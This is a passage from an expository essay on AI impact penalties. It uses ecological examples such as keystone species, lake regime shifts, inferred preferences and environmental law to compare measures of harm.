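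A designer with a complete model of the shore would not need keystone weights. Inaction rollouts would predict the seven later losses, and a penalty that counted missing species would rise from 1 to 8. The weights substitute for this forecast when nobody can make it, so the penalty is only as good as the evidence for the weights.

They are also a crude substitute because they give every member of a species equal weight. An agent that took half of the sea stars would receive half of the full penalty, but the remaining half might control the mussels almost as well as before, or might be too few to control them at all.

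### The choice of trait

The designer has to choose the trait t before estimating any weight, and this choice can reverse the result. Paine counted species that hold space on the rock. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment*, point out that many other species live in mussel beds, on the shells, between them and in the mud underneath. The table uses Paine's count and Lafferty and Suchanek's approximate figures for all species on Tatoosh Island, also in Washington, and again assumes that sea stars are 2% of the biomass.

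| Trait | With sea stars | Without sea stars | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species attached to the rock | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| All species in the community | 45 | 300 | −283 |

Removing the sea stars lowers diversity by the narrower count and raises it more than sixfold by the wider one. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it would discourage an agent from removing them in both cases, and about twelve times as strongly when the number of species increases. The penalty therefore shows that the sea star is influential, but someone still has to decide whether its influence is worth preserving.

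### Keystones in some places and not others

Even with an agreed trait, a weight measured at one site may be wrong at another. Power and colleagues report that *Pisaster* is clearly a keystone on wave-exposed headlands in Oregon, but that its effect is weak or absent in sheltered spots, sometimes only tens of metres away. Fewer young mussels arrive in the sheltered spots, and at one site shifting sand buries and kills those that do.

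Weights can also change over time. In some Californian rivers, certain fish are keystones after winter floods but not in drought years. In a Wisconsin lake, predatory fish such as pike and bass are keystones when the phosphorus supply is low or moderate, but not when it is high. An agent that managed fertiliser around such a lake could therefore change the importance of the fish without touching them, and weights set beforehand would then be wrong.

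Keystone predators are hard to recognise by their traits. Otters and *Pisaster* both eat large amounts of prey that would otherwise dominate, but Power and colleagues describe a survey of well-studied marine and freshwater systems that found the same preference for dominant prey in systems with and without keystone predators. None of eleven other traits reliably distinguished these systems either. Even so, researchers have called more than 200 species keystones, according to an analysis reported in Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on 'Keystone Species'*. A designer who gave all of them a high weight would be relying on very uneven evidence.

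### Finding keystones without removing them

The most convincing way to show that a species is a keystone is to remove it, which is what the penalty is meant to prevent. Ecologists can limit the damage by working on a small plot, as Paine did. But they may learn little about nearby rocks from a small plot, as on the Oregon shore, and they cannot set aside part of a unique lake or of the world's climate for an experiment.

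Removal experiments can also take a long time. In one desert study, the strong effects appeared only after kangaroo rats had been absent from the plots for more than ten years, by which time the funding had ended. Testing combinations of species is harder still, since 15 species can be combined in more than 32,000 ways. Power and colleagues recommend learning as much as possible from removals that have already happened. Much of what ecologists know about otters and whales, for example, comes from the consequences of hunting.

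Bacteria are easier to study because researchers can assemble the same community many times and leave out a different species each time. In *Structured interactions explain the absence of keystone species in synthetic microcosms*, Mizrahi, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 marine species in eight growth media, a total of 128 omissions. After two weeks, 115 of the omissions made no difference to which other species survived. Twelve changed whether one other species survived, and one changed whether two did. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that none of the species was a keystone.

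This result was surprising because many theoretical studies had predicted that keystones would be common. Mizrahi and colleagues could reproduce it in a simulation only when they replaced random interactions with a hierarchy, in which a species that suffered badly from one competitor tended to suffer from others too. A designer who took weights from the random model would therefore restrict an agent's actions to protect keystones that do not exist.

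The experiment was a weak test for some species. In the medium based on the sugar raffinose, only five of the 16 species survived even when all started together, so eleven of the omissions involved species that would have disappeared anyway. The researchers also left species out from the beginning, and an established community might respond differently to a loss. Other experiments have found keystone species. Mizrahi and colleagues cite a seven-species community from maize roots in which leaving out one bacterium eliminated five others. *Keystone protist suppression triggers mesopredator release and biotic homogenization* reports wide changes in soil communities after researchers suppressed a single-celled predator.

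Researchers have tried several ways to identify keystones from data alone. As *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability* explains, they often look for scarce microbes with many connections in a network, then simulate removing them to see whether the network stays connected. This tests a microbe's importance to the network, which may differ from its importance to the living community. If the connections only show which microbes tend to occur together, two microbes may be connected just because they thrive in the same conditions. Amit and Bashan (2023), in *Top-down identification of keystone taxa in the microbiome*, estimate each microbe's total influence on all the others without mapping individual interactions. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying keystone species in microbial communities using deep learning*, use a neural network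 for the same purpose.

In a recent study of gut bacteria, simulations predicted the effects of leaving out a species moderately well. Gallo and Bucci (2026), in *Dynamical Systems–Constrained Metabolic Modeling Enables Forecasting of Host-Microbiome Dynamics*, combined equations for population growth with models of each bacterium's metabolism. They simulated communities drawn from 25 species, with and without each species, and compared the results with laboratory measurements. The simulated and measured effects on the overall mix of chemicals had a correlation of 0.44. For butyrate, a fatty acid that some gut bacteria produce, the correlation was 0.49 across 298 omissions, so the simulations accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

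The model identified the bacterium with the greatest influence on butyrate, so this approach may be good enough to choose one or two species for a protected list, but it is much less suitable for setting a precise weight for every species. Each simulation of a reduced community also started from measurements of that community, so Gallo and Bucci did not test whether the model could predict the effects of leaving out a species before anyone had done so.

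### Species in reserve

Suppose two species spread the seeds of a forest's trees, and either could do so alone. Removing one has no effect on the forest as long as the other remains, so both have an index of zero. An agent with fixed weights could eliminate both without penalty, even though the trees would then have no way to spread. If the designer recalculated the weights after every loss, the second species would become a keystone as soon as the first was gone, but the agent would still have removed the first without penalty.

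Power and colleagues describe a similar case on Mangaia, in the Cook Islands, where all the birds that ate fruit or nectar died out after people settled there. One species of fruit bat is now the only flying animal left that can carry the larger seeds. The bat became more important because the birds disappeared, and a survey made while the birds were still common could have missed its importance.

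Species that seem unnecessary can also protect a forest against future losses. Suppose three species spread the seeds, and a severe drought has a 10% chance of eliminating each of them, independently of the others. The chance of losing all three is 0.1%. If an agent removes one species, the chance of losing the rest rises to 1%, and if it removes two, to 10%. The remaining animals still spread the seeds, so the forest looks the same and the keystone penalty stays at zero, even though removing two species increases the risk from the next drought a hundredfold.

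Power and colleagues suggest treating species with similar effects as a "keystone guild", and a designer could give the guild a single weight. But if the weight applied to the guild's total biomass, the agent would still have no reason to protect the first species, since the others might multiply and fill the gap. The penalty would have to depend on the number of species and on how differently they respond to a shock. If the same drought always killed all three seed carriers, having three would give no more protection than having one.

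These differences may matter more for stability than the interactions that keystone weights measure. Drawing on simulations, laboratory studies and analyses of field experiments, Petchey, Polazzo and colleagues (2026) found in *Response balance* that a community's stability depends largely on how each species responds to a disturbance, and only weakly on how the species affect one another. Ecologists might be able to predict these responses from traits, without removing any species, but Petchey and colleagues do not yet know how to collect the necessary data over large areas.

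## Harm as damage to what people value

Whichever measure of harm a designer adopts, someone has to make choices that ecology doesn't settle. Depending on the measure, they must choose which features make up a state, which goals count as options, which regime is worth keeping or which trait a keystone supports. If harm is damage to what people value, these choices determine whether a change is harmful. An agent can use facts about a system's dynamics to predict the result of its action, but the action is harmful only if that result is worse for someone or destroys something that someone cares about.

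If a probe warmed a methane lake on a lifeless moon until the lake shifted to a new regime and stayed there, few people would say the probe had harmed anything. Yet the equations could be the same as for the model lake, with the same threshold and hysteresis. Some people might see harm because they think an untouched landscape has worth of its own, but that is a value judgment and does not follow from the equations.

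### The chemical plant

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The plant can make its product by several reactions, each with different waste products. Some of this waste is harmless, such as oxygen, and some is toxic. The system earns reward for the rate of production and loses reward for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. Because the penalty depends only on mass, the system has a reason to choose a reaction that releases little waste, even if most of that waste is poison.

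Suppose two reactions each earn 10 points. One releases 5 tonnes of oxygen and the other releases 1 tonne of a toxic compound. If the penalty is β points per tonne released, the first scores 10 − 5β and the second scores 10 − β. The toxic reaction scores higher at every β above zero, so raising the penalty never makes the agent choose the oxygen reaction. Once β is above 10, both scores are negative and the agent shuts down the plant.

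A penalty on lost resilience could fail in the same way. Suppose the waste goes into a river, and the toxic compound causes cancer in people who drink the water but does not affect the fish, plants or microbes, so the river stays as far from any threshold as before. If the oxygen disturbed the river's ecology even slightly, this penalty would also favour releasing the toxic compound over the oxygen.

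Lindner and colleagues point out that such penalties discourage good side effects too. If the agent found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, people would want it to do so, but the penalty would give it a reason not to.

A designer can correct both faults by stating which effects are good and which are bad. The auxiliary goals in an attainable utility penalty could include clean drinking water. The main practical objection to defining harm by what people value is that the designer then has to describe those values well enough to cover every state the agent might reach. Impact penalties were supposed to make that unnecessary.

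Lindner and colleagues also suggest asking the designer for feedback when the impact score is high. This would not be enough in the plant, because the toxic reaction has the lower score and might never prompt a question.

### Preferences in the state of the world

A penalty on change makes sense because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) used this fact more directly in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. Their robot looks at a room when it arrives and infers what the person who lives there must care about for the room to have ended up that way.

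They call the person Alice and assume that her reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. The robot looks for the weights θ that best explain what it sees:

θ* = the θ that maximises p(s₀ | θ)

Here s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room. The algorithm calculates the probability of s₀ by adding up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to it, assuming that Alice usually chose actions that served her preferences. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of Alice's inferred reward and the reward its designer specified.

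A simplified calculation shows why an intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose she has crossed the room ten times. Someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on 30% of crossings, and someone who did would break it on 1%. The chance that the vase is still whole is 2.8% if she doesn't care and 90% if she does. If the robot started by assigning equal probability to both, it should now assign about 97% to her caring. However, if the vase stands in a corner she never goes near, it would be whole either way, so its condition is not evidence of whether she cares.

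*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives another example, in which a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet isn't worn, people must have been walking around it, so the robot should too.

Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in small gridworlds. The table shows the results when the robot knew where Alice had started.

| Desired behaviour | Task reward only | State deviation penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
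|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

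With the state deviation penalty, the robot immediately broke the moving train, because a broken train stays in one place. Shah and colleagues' method gave no weight to the train's position, which kept changing regardless of what Alice wanted. In the battery test, both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery. The robot that inferred preferences concluded from the one missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run. It also concluded that she disliked batteries, since the evidence hardly distinguished the two explanations.

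In the last test, the vase is in the corner. The robot passed this test when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then also considered routes on which she could have broken the vase.

These tests required hand-chosen features and a perfect model of the environment. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned models. Their algorithm could learn to reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single state of the robot performing it.

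Shah and colleagues' method has a more basic limit that matters for ecosystems. They note that it would not infer people's preference for oxygen in the air, because the air contains oxygen in spite of what people do. It would also miss a preference for a clear lake that nobody has ever had to look after.

A lake that has been turbid for decades would be misleading in another way, because it might suggest that people do not mind turbid water. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, give other reasons why such lakes seldom recover. The turbid state is resilient. Clean water has no market price, so farmers have little incentive to reduce pollution. Farming and property interests also have more political power than the people who want a clean lake. An algorithm with a good model of the lake could account for the difficulty of restoring it, but it would still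 treat the outcome of this conflict as one person's wishes.

Inferred preferences also tend to favour the present state, while a task usually requires changing it. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell Alice about such conflicts and ask what she wants.

### Resilience of what to what?

Carpenter and colleagues study resilience and want others to measure it, but they argue that nobody can assess a system's resilience without first specifying which state of the system and which disturbances they mean. Their subtitle is the question "Resilience of What to What?" For a lake, the answer might be the resilience of clear water to a sudden load of phosphorus after heavy rain.

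The answer must also specify a period of time. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that iron axes probably helped early farming societies to persist, because people could clear more forest and grow more food. Once too little forest remained, leaving fields fallow could no longer restore the soil. The axes had therefore increased the societies' resilience in one period but reduced it in the next.

Resilience can also be undesirable, and Carpenter and colleagues give polluted water supplies and dictatorships as examples. A discussion published by The Nature of Cities adds two questions, "resilience for whom, and decided by whom?", and mentions social systems that perpetuate corruption, racism, injustice and poverty. A poverty trap shows how this can happen. A family without savings cannot buy fertiliser, so its harvest is too small for it to save anything. If someone gives the family a little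 money, it spends the money on food and is soon as poor as before. In dynamical systems terms, the gift is a disturbance, and the family's poverty is resilient because it absorbs it.

To see how this affects a penalty, suppose the model lake's loss rate b is 0.52 and an agent cuts the phosphorus inflow from 0.05 to 0.03. The table gives the distance to the threshold from each of the two states.

| Regime | Inflow 0.05 | Inflow 0.03 |
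|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.453 | 0.684 |
| Turbid | 0.735 | 0.415 |

The cut makes the present regime more resilient if the lake is clear but less resilient if it is turbid, and a further cut to below 0.0196 would destroy the turbid regime. An agent penalized for any loss of resilience would therefore lose reward for starting to clean a turbid lake. To avoid this, the designer has to specify that only the clear regime deserves protection, and the farmers Mäler and colleagues describe might not agree.

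Lake Mendota in Wisconsin shows how persistent an unwanted regime can be. Its water quality collapsed after farming intensified following the Second World War. Managers finished diverting sewage from the lake in 1971, but sources such as fertiliser, manure and runoff from the growing city replaced the phosphorus. A later project to reduce erosion failed because farmers had no reason to take part. In the 1980s managers stocked the lake with pike and walleye to eat the small fish, so that more water fleas would survive to graze on algae. This worked for a few years, until anglers caught many of the new fish and the rains of 1993 washed in the largest load of phosphorus ever measured there. Another project began in 1998 to halve the pollution from farms and building sites. Carpenter and colleagues report that people have restored very few turbid lakes, and that many of those need continual management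 to stay clear.

People can also change their minds about which regime they want. In western New South Wales, Aboriginal people used to burn the land, which kept it open and grassy. Sheep farmers removed them, stopped the burning and grazed the grass heavily, so shrubs spread. Once the shrubs were dense, too little grass remained to carry a fire that could kill them, and the land could stay that way for decades. This was bad for wool. In the 1990s, however, the price of goat meat rose until goats were worth more than sheep, and goats eat shrubs. The same regime had become useful to farmers who switched, although its dynamics were no different. (It may not stay useful, since goats avoid some shrubs and those may take over.)

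Only some resilience researchers use the word as a neutral measure. An analysis in *Community Resilience to Climate Change* sorts ten definitions of resilience into descriptive, normative and mixed. Holling's 1973 definition is descriptive, so a dictatorship can be resilient under it. Some later definitions include approval of what persists. A designer who calculates resilience in Holling's sense still needs to show that what persists is good.

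### Individuals in a system that survives

Protecting a regime may not protect the individuals in it, even if everyone agrees on the regime. Suppose a herd of 1,000 deer can recover from any loss that leaves at least 200 alive. An agent kills 100 deer to keep a road clear. The distance to the threshold falls from 800 to 700, then returns to 800 as the herd breeds. A penalty on lasting loss of resilience would be zero, even though the agent killed 100 animals. Similarly, a town of 50,000 could lose ten people a year to toxic waste and continue to function as before.

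If a system's persistence is what matters, a population can replace its members, and on some definitions an ecosystem can replace its species, without being harmed. *Community Resilience to Climate Change* describes a line of research in which the loss of a species need not matter if the critical structure and key processes persist. The loss would still matter to people who care about that species.

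Protecting resilience can even be a reason to kill. If the deer were overgrazing a hillside that was close to turning into bare rock, shooting some of them would make the hillside more resilient. Many people accept this reasoning for deer, but almost nobody would accept it for humans. Philosophers raised this objection to Callicott's land ethic when they argued that it would require massacring people.

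Callicott answers the charge by saying that the land ethic adds to older duties, such as the prohibition on killing people, without replacing them. This answer relies on values that do not come from ecology. By the same reasoning, an agent penalized for lost resilience would also need a separate protection for individuals. Richens and colleagues' measure of harm would be one candidate, since it compares how each person fares with how that person would have fared otherwise.

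The deer are also a problem for defining harm by what people value. If nobody minded their deaths, those deaths would not count as harm, yet a wounded deer suffers whether or not anyone cares. One could widen the definition to include whatever is good or bad for any being that can suffer. Harm to the deer would then count, but damage to a forest would count only if it made the forest less useful to people or animals.

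People's values are also an incomplete guide because people often do not know what they depend on. Someone who loves a forest may never have thought about the bats that spread its seeds. An agent that protected only the things people mentioned could destroy the forest by removing the bats. An agent therefore needs to know the forest's dynamics as well as people's wishes.

### Protecting named things by testing recovery

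This suggests the best defence of resilience. People name what they want to protect, and the system's capacity to recover then helps determine whether a particular change counts as damage. For example, once people have made the value judgment that a lake should be clear rather than turbid, whether it will recover from a given load of phosphorus is a factual question. Several legal and regulatory definitions already work roughly like this.

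The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2004/35/CE* (2004) governs liability for environmental damage in the European Union. Article 2 defines damage to protected species and natural habitats as significant adverse effects on "reaching or maintaining the favourable conservation status" of those species or habitats. Lawmakers have therefore chosen what to protect before anyone assesses recovery.

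Annex I of the Directive sets out how to judge whether the effects are significant. Assessors compare the damaged site with its baseline condition, using data such as the number of individuals, the area they cover, their rarity and their role in conserving the species or habitat. They also consider how well the species can reproduce and the habitat can regenerate. These criteria include much of what the other definitions of harm would measure, but the annex allows authorities to disregard some kinds of damage.

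One exemption covers losses within the "natural fluctuations regarded as normal" for that species or habitat. Another covers damage from which the species or habitat will recover "within a short time and without intervention", either to its baseline condition or to one at least as good, solely through its own dynamics. An agent that followed these rules would not lose reward for every change in a fish population, and it could not excuse damage by promising to repair it later.

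Damage with a proven effect on human health, however, always counts as significant. If the chemical plant's waste had made people ill, the damage would count as significant even if the river recovered quickly. Lawmakers evidently did not think an ecosystem's recovery could make up for harm to a person.

The exemption for natural fluctuations can miss a loss of resilience. Suppose the model lake were a protected habitat where storms often raise phosphorus by 0.4. If an agent raised the inflow from 0.05 to 0.07, phosphorus would rise by only 0.11, well within the normal range, but the lake's chance of recovering from the next storm would fall from 75.5% to 27.5%. Although nothing in the exemption would alert the authorities to this loss, they could still find the damage significant, because the exemption is optional and Annex I also mentions the capacity for natural regeneration.

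The annex gives no figure for "a short time" either. The European Commission has since issued *Guidelines providing a common understanding of the term 'environmental damage'*, which suggests the definition was hard to apply on its own.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gives a figure in its *International Guidelines for the Management of Deep-Sea Fisheries in the High Seas* (2008). The guidelines are meant to protect vulnerable marine ecosystems, such as slow-growing communities on the seabed that trawling gear can easily destroy. A "significant adverse impact" is one that compromises the structure or function of an ecosystem in any of three ways:

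- It makes populations less able to replace themselves.
- It reduces the long-term natural productivity of habitats.
- It causes a significant loss of species, habitats or community types that is more than temporary.

Under the guidelines, an impact is temporary if the ecosystem can recover within an acceptable time, "in the order of 5-20 years" depending on the case. The guidelines also require people to assess vulnerability to specific threats, so they cover both halves of Carpenter and colleagues' question.

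Under the FAO rule, an impact is also more than temporary if the disturbance is expected to recur before recovery is complete. If a seabed community needs 12 years to recover from trawling, the impact of one visit would be temporary, but the impact of a visit every eight years would not, because the community would never fully recover. A penalty based on each visit separately could fail to account for this, so under the FAO guidelines, governments should assess impacts individually, in combination and cumulatively.

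A panel of twelve lawyers proposed a definition of ecocide as an international crime in *Commentary and Core Text* (2021), published by the Stop Ecocide Foundation. It would cover unlawful or wanton acts by someone who knows the acts are likely to cause severe environmental damage that is also "either widespread or long-term". Damage is long-term if it is irreversible or "cannot be redressed through natural recovery within a reasonable period of time". Interpretations of similar terms in earlier treaties ranged from a few months to several decades. The panel considered these limits somewhat arbitrary and let the period depend on the circumstances.

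Recovery matters less here than in the EU and FAO rules. Severe, widespread damage would meet the definition even if the environment recovered quickly. The panel also wanted to allow projects such as housing and transport links, which can do lasting damage but benefit society. An otherwise lawful act is therefore ecocide only if it is wanton, meaning that the person recklessly disregards damage "clearly excessive in relation to the social and economic benefits anticipated". This comparison requires a judgment about value, which measuring recovery cannot provide.

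In one respect, the proposal is closer to the ecologists' view of harm than the EU exemptions are. A prosecutor would have to show that the act was likely to cause the damage, but not that the damage had happened. Creating a serious risk could be enough, just as Holling thought that fishing had harmed the trout of Lake Michigan before their population collapsed.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) comes closest to the idea of a regime shift in its Red List of Ecosystems, which ranks ecosystems by their risk of collapse. An ecosystem has collapsed when it has lost its defining features and a different type of ecosystem has replaced it. Assessors first have to describe those features and decide how much change would amount to losing them. The definition does not require a threshold in the dynamics, so a lake that changed gradually, with only one attractor throughout,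 could still collapse if it lost the species that defined it.

The EU and FAO rules test whether a system will return after a particular disturbance and how soon, which does not measure ecological resilience either. These tests combine the basin of attraction with a deadline. Systems often recover more slowly near a threshold, as the clear lake does at the higher inflow, so an assessor can use the deadline to detect some loss of resilience indirectly. But the assessor would notice the lake's loss only by looking at how it responded to a later disturbance.

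### Recovery tests in practice

Under a 2006 UN resolution, states committed to prohibiting bottom fishing on the high seas unless they could show that it would not cause significant adverse impacts on vulnerable ecosystems. *Improving impact assessments to reduce impacts of deep-sea fisheries* (Kaikkonen, Amaro and colleagues, 2024) examined how governments and fisheries organisations had applied the FAO guidelines, comparing nine of the resulting assessments with the FAO criteria. Two or three reviewers read each assessment.

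None of the nine met all the criteria. Five did not define a significant adverse impact, and only one, for the Northwest Atlantic, quantified such impacts. Four contained no information about the environment or habitats in the fishing area, and seven did not consider cumulative impacts. Several concluded that the risk was low and that protective measures were unnecessary, mostly without thorough justification. None described any monitoring of how fishing affected the vulnerable ecosystems, so nobody could have used them to check whether the seabed was recovering.

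The nine assessments may not be typical, because Kaikkonen and colleagues could study only the documents they could obtain and could not find out how many others existed. Fisheries organisations may also hold information that the assessments left out.

The vagueness of the recovery test was probably not the main problem. Kaikkonen and colleagues cite estimates that damaged seabed communities and fish populations take decades to centuries to recover. Much of this damage would last well beyond a limit of 5 to 20 years, so assessors would rarely need to argue about the exact figure. They more often lacked, or did not present, basic information about what lived on the seabed. Many were also judging their own country's fishing fleet.

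Managers in the United States had similar trouble with resilience as a general goal. Brown and Williams found in 2015 that federal agencies had put the word into their plans and policies, but few were managing ecosystems for resilience, especially over large areas. The reasons included a lack of measures, poor understanding of the systems, unsuitable laws and too little money. Brown and Williams thought agencies would need measurable standards before resilience could become a legal requirement.

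Missing data would also be a problem for other definitions of harm. Measuring state deviation requires a baseline, and an assessor who does not know what lived on the seabed before trawling cannot say how far it has changed. But a recovery test requires both a baseline and a forecast of how the community will grow back, and in the deep sea, checking that forecast may take longer than the fishery lasts.

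## Does a resilience penalty detect anything the others miss?

In the model lake, nobody has to guess whether the water will recover, because the equation gives the answer for any action. This makes the lake a good place to compare the measures of harm. Suppose the loss rate b is 0.52, the inflow is 0.05 and the lake has settled at its clear level of 0.126. An agent then does one of three things:

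- **Action A** releases a single dose of 0.25. Phosphorus jumps to 0.376, which is below the threshold of 0.579, and the lake clears again.
- **Action B** raises the inflow to 0.07 for good. The clear level moves to 0.236 and the threshold falls to 0.401.
- **Action C** releases a single dose of 0.50. Phosphorus jumps to 0.626, and the lake turns turbid and settles at 1.314.

Once the lake has settled, one storm arrives. Small storms are common and large ones are rare. In this example, the storm's dose follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, so the chance that it exceeds s is e^(−s/0.1).

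| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate state deviation | 0.25 | Near 0 | 0.50 |
| Long-run state deviation, without storms | 0 | 0.11 | 1.19 |
| Undiscounted unreachability of the earlier state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to the threshold after settling | 0.453 | 0.165 | Lost |
| Probability of being turbid after one storm | 1% | 19% | 100% |

Immediate deviation ranks B as the least harmful of the three, although B does lasting damage and A does not. If the agent can cut the inflow below 0.0196, it can undo even the flip, so unreachability does not distinguish the actions. A discount factor below 1 would separate them, but only by how long the repair takes.

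Long-run deviation ranks the three actions correctly. If an agent's inaction rollout is long enough, its penalty will therefore be largest for C and zero for A, even if the designer knew nothing about thresholds. Measuring resilience does not change the ranking of these three actions.

A resilience penalty does change how serious B looks. By long-run deviation, B is 9% as bad as C. Measured by the added probability of a turbid lake after one storm, it is about 18% as bad. With ten storms, spaced so that the lake settles between them, the lake has an 88% chance of flipping under B and a 10% chance if the agent does nothing. B is then nearly as bad as C, which a rollout without storms would not show.

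### An action that leaves the water unchanged

The storm-free rollout does not detect a fourth action at all. The agent could partly dam the outlet, lowering b from 0.52 to 0.40, and cut the inflow to about 0.035 to compensate. Phosphorus would stay at 0.126, so state deviation would be zero both immediately and in the long run, and swimmers would notice no difference in the water.

But the threshold has fallen from 0.579 to 0.322, and the chance that one storm tips the lake has risen from 1% to 14%. With b this low, a tipped lake would stay turbid even if the farmers stopped using fertiliser. A designer could detect this change by measuring the distance to the threshold or by adding storms to the rollout.

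A deviation penalty can also apply to an improvement. If the agent cuts the inflow from 0.05 to 0.03 and leaves the outlet alone, the clear level falls to 0.066. The long-run deviation is 0.06, more than half of B's, even though the chance of a flip drops from 1.1% to 0.1%.

### A penalty on exit probability

A designer could build a penalty from the last row of the table. The formula below is an illustration made for this comparison and not a published proposal:

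exit penalty = P(exit within time T, given the action) − P(exit within time T, given the baseline)

Here "exit" means leaving a regime the designer has named, such as clear water. The baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing. The agent's reward falls by β times this amount. With one storm, the penalty is 0 for A, 0.18 for B, 0.99 for C and 0.13 for the dam.

*Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) lists the distance to a basin's boundary among the existing measures of resilience. Exit probability combines this distance with a forecast of the shocks, so it can also detect changes in the expected shocks, which distance alone would miss.

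The penalty depends partly on when the storm arrives. If it arrives immediately after the dose in action A, phosphorus is at 0.376, only 0.203 from the threshold, and the storm has a 13% chance of tipping the lake. The penalty for A is then 0.12 instead of 0. An agent would do better to release its dose in a dry month.

An agent can also change the shocks. Suppose it strips the plants from the banks, so that the average storm washes in 0.2 instead of 0.1. The lake's phosphorus and threshold stay the same, so the distance between them does too, and strictly speaking so does its ecological resilience. But the chance of a flip rises from 1% to 10%. Kuhn and Wrzaczek allow for something similar in their resilience index, where shocks become more frequent as a resource is depleted. Their example is a shrinking forest, which warms the region around it and so makes droughts and fires more likely.

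A resilience penalty also adds up slow damage correctly. Suppose an agent raises the inflow from 0.05 to 0.07 in twenty small steps, and at each step its designer compares the lake's new exit probability with the one it would have had at the previous inflow. Each penalty is small, but the intermediate terms cancel and the total is still 0.18, so the agent gains nothing by splitting the change up. A rule that penalized only crossing the lake's threshold would assign no penalty to any of the twenty steps.

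The formula's main weakness is that its result depends heavily on the assumed storms. If the mean dose is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the penalty for B drops from 0.18 to 0.04. If all doses between 0 and 0.6 are equally likely, it rises to 0.48. The highest penalty is 13 times the lowest for the same action on the same lake, and records are thinnest for the largest storms, which matter most.

### What rollouts with storms already contain

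None of this requires new mathematics. If a designer records only whether the lake ends up clear or turbid, and the model includes the storms, Armstrong and Levinstein's R is the same size as the exit penalty.

Attainable utility can also reproduce the exit penalty, using a single auxiliary goal worth 1 if the lake is clear at time T and 0 otherwise. If nobody intervenes after the agent's action, the expected value of this goal is 1 minus the exit probability, so the change in that value is the exit penalty.

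The condition that nobody intervenes matters because attainable utility usually assumes the best policy, and under that policy the agent would lower the inflow again before the storm. The designer therefore has to calculate the value for an agent that carries on as it would have done, or that may be switched off or busy elsewhere.

For a measure based on what people value, the relation is just as direct. Let V be the value of the lake at the end and p the exit probability. Then

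expected V = V(clear) − p × [V(clear) − V(turbid)]

so an action that raises p costs people the rise in p times the difference between the two lakes. If a clear lake is worth 100 and a turbid one 40, action B has an expected cost of 0.18 × 60, or about 11, apart from any effect of slightly higher phosphorus in the clear lake. It would be worth doing for an extra harvest of 15 but not for one of 5.

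If a designer had a reliable value for each condition of the lake and simulated the storms, a separate resilience penalty would be unnecessary and would count the same risk twice. The exit penalty is useful when the designer knows less. The designer still has to decide that the clear regime is worth keeping, but doesn't need a value for every phosphorus level or a separate account of anglers, swimmers and farmers, because the weight β takes the place of the missing 60.

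### The price of resilience

Economists arrived at the same product of probability and loss when they tried to include resilience in national and regional accounts of inclusive wealth, which is the total value of a society's capital, including land, machinery and nature. Each kind of capital has a shadow price, the change in expected future welfare from having one more unit of it. Development counts as sustainable if inclusive wealth does not fall.

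A lake or a field can keep producing as before while it moves towards a threshold, and ordinary accounts would show no loss. *Measuring sustainability under regime shift uncertainty* (Mäler and Li, 2010) therefore treats resilience in Holling's sense as a form of capital, and derives its shadow price from its effect on the probability of a future regime shift.

Walker, Pearson and colleagues (2010), in *Incorporating Resilience in the Assessment of Inclusive Wealth*, tried this on the Goulburn-Broken Catchment, a farming region in south-eastern Australia. Farmers there had cleared trees that used to take up rainwater and had added irrigation water, so the groundwater was rising. When it comes within about 2 metres of the surface, the soil draws it upwards along with dissolved salt. The salt damages the soil's structure, and the damage lasts for decades. About 500 pumps keep the groundwater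 down.

The stock of resilience is the distance between the water table and the 2-metre threshold. With the water 3 metres down in 1991, the region had 10 decimetres of it. The price of one more decimetre is

price = sum over months t of ΔS(t) × (U₁ − U₂) / (1 + δ)^t

S(t) is the probability that the land has not turned salty by month t, and ΔS(t) is how much the extra decimetre raises S(t). U₁ and U₂ are the monthly benefits from the land before and after a flip, and δ is the monthly discount rate. Since S is 1 minus the exit probability, each term multiplies a fall in exit probability by the loss a flip would cause.

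To estimate S, Walker and colleagues fitted a curve to monthly water-table records that began in 1974. The chance of a flip in any month is

0.4583 × e^(−2.75X)

where X is the resilience in metres. This has the same exponential form as the chance that a storm tips the model lake. At 1 metre it is 2.9%, and at 1.5 metres it is 0.7%.

They priced each decimetre of resilience at about 4.6 million Australian dollars if rainfall returned to normal, and 5.7 million if the current drought continued. Between 1991 and 2001 the water table fell by half a metre, so the region gained 5 decimetres of resilience, worth 23 or 29 million dollars. They held every other form of capital constant, so accounts without resilience would have shown no change. At the normal-rainfall price, pumps able to lower the water table by a metre would be worth up to 46 million dollars.

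Walker and colleagues report the gain as 7.0% of the region's 1991 wealth in a normal climate. Their figure for that wealth appears to contain a mistake, because they multiply the price of horticultural land by the much larger area of dairy land. With the areas they list for each, the gain is about 13%.

The prices are sensitive to how quickly the monthly chance of turning salty falls as the water recedes. Two other curves that also give a 2.9% chance at 1 metre produce prices of 3.1 and 1.8 million dollars in a normal climate. The fitted chances also look high. The land did not turn salty between 1991 and 2001, but if the water table fell steadily over that decade, the fitted chances imply that this outcome had only about a 15% chance of happening. Walker and colleagues say that their results cannot guide real decisions, and present them as a demonstration of the method.

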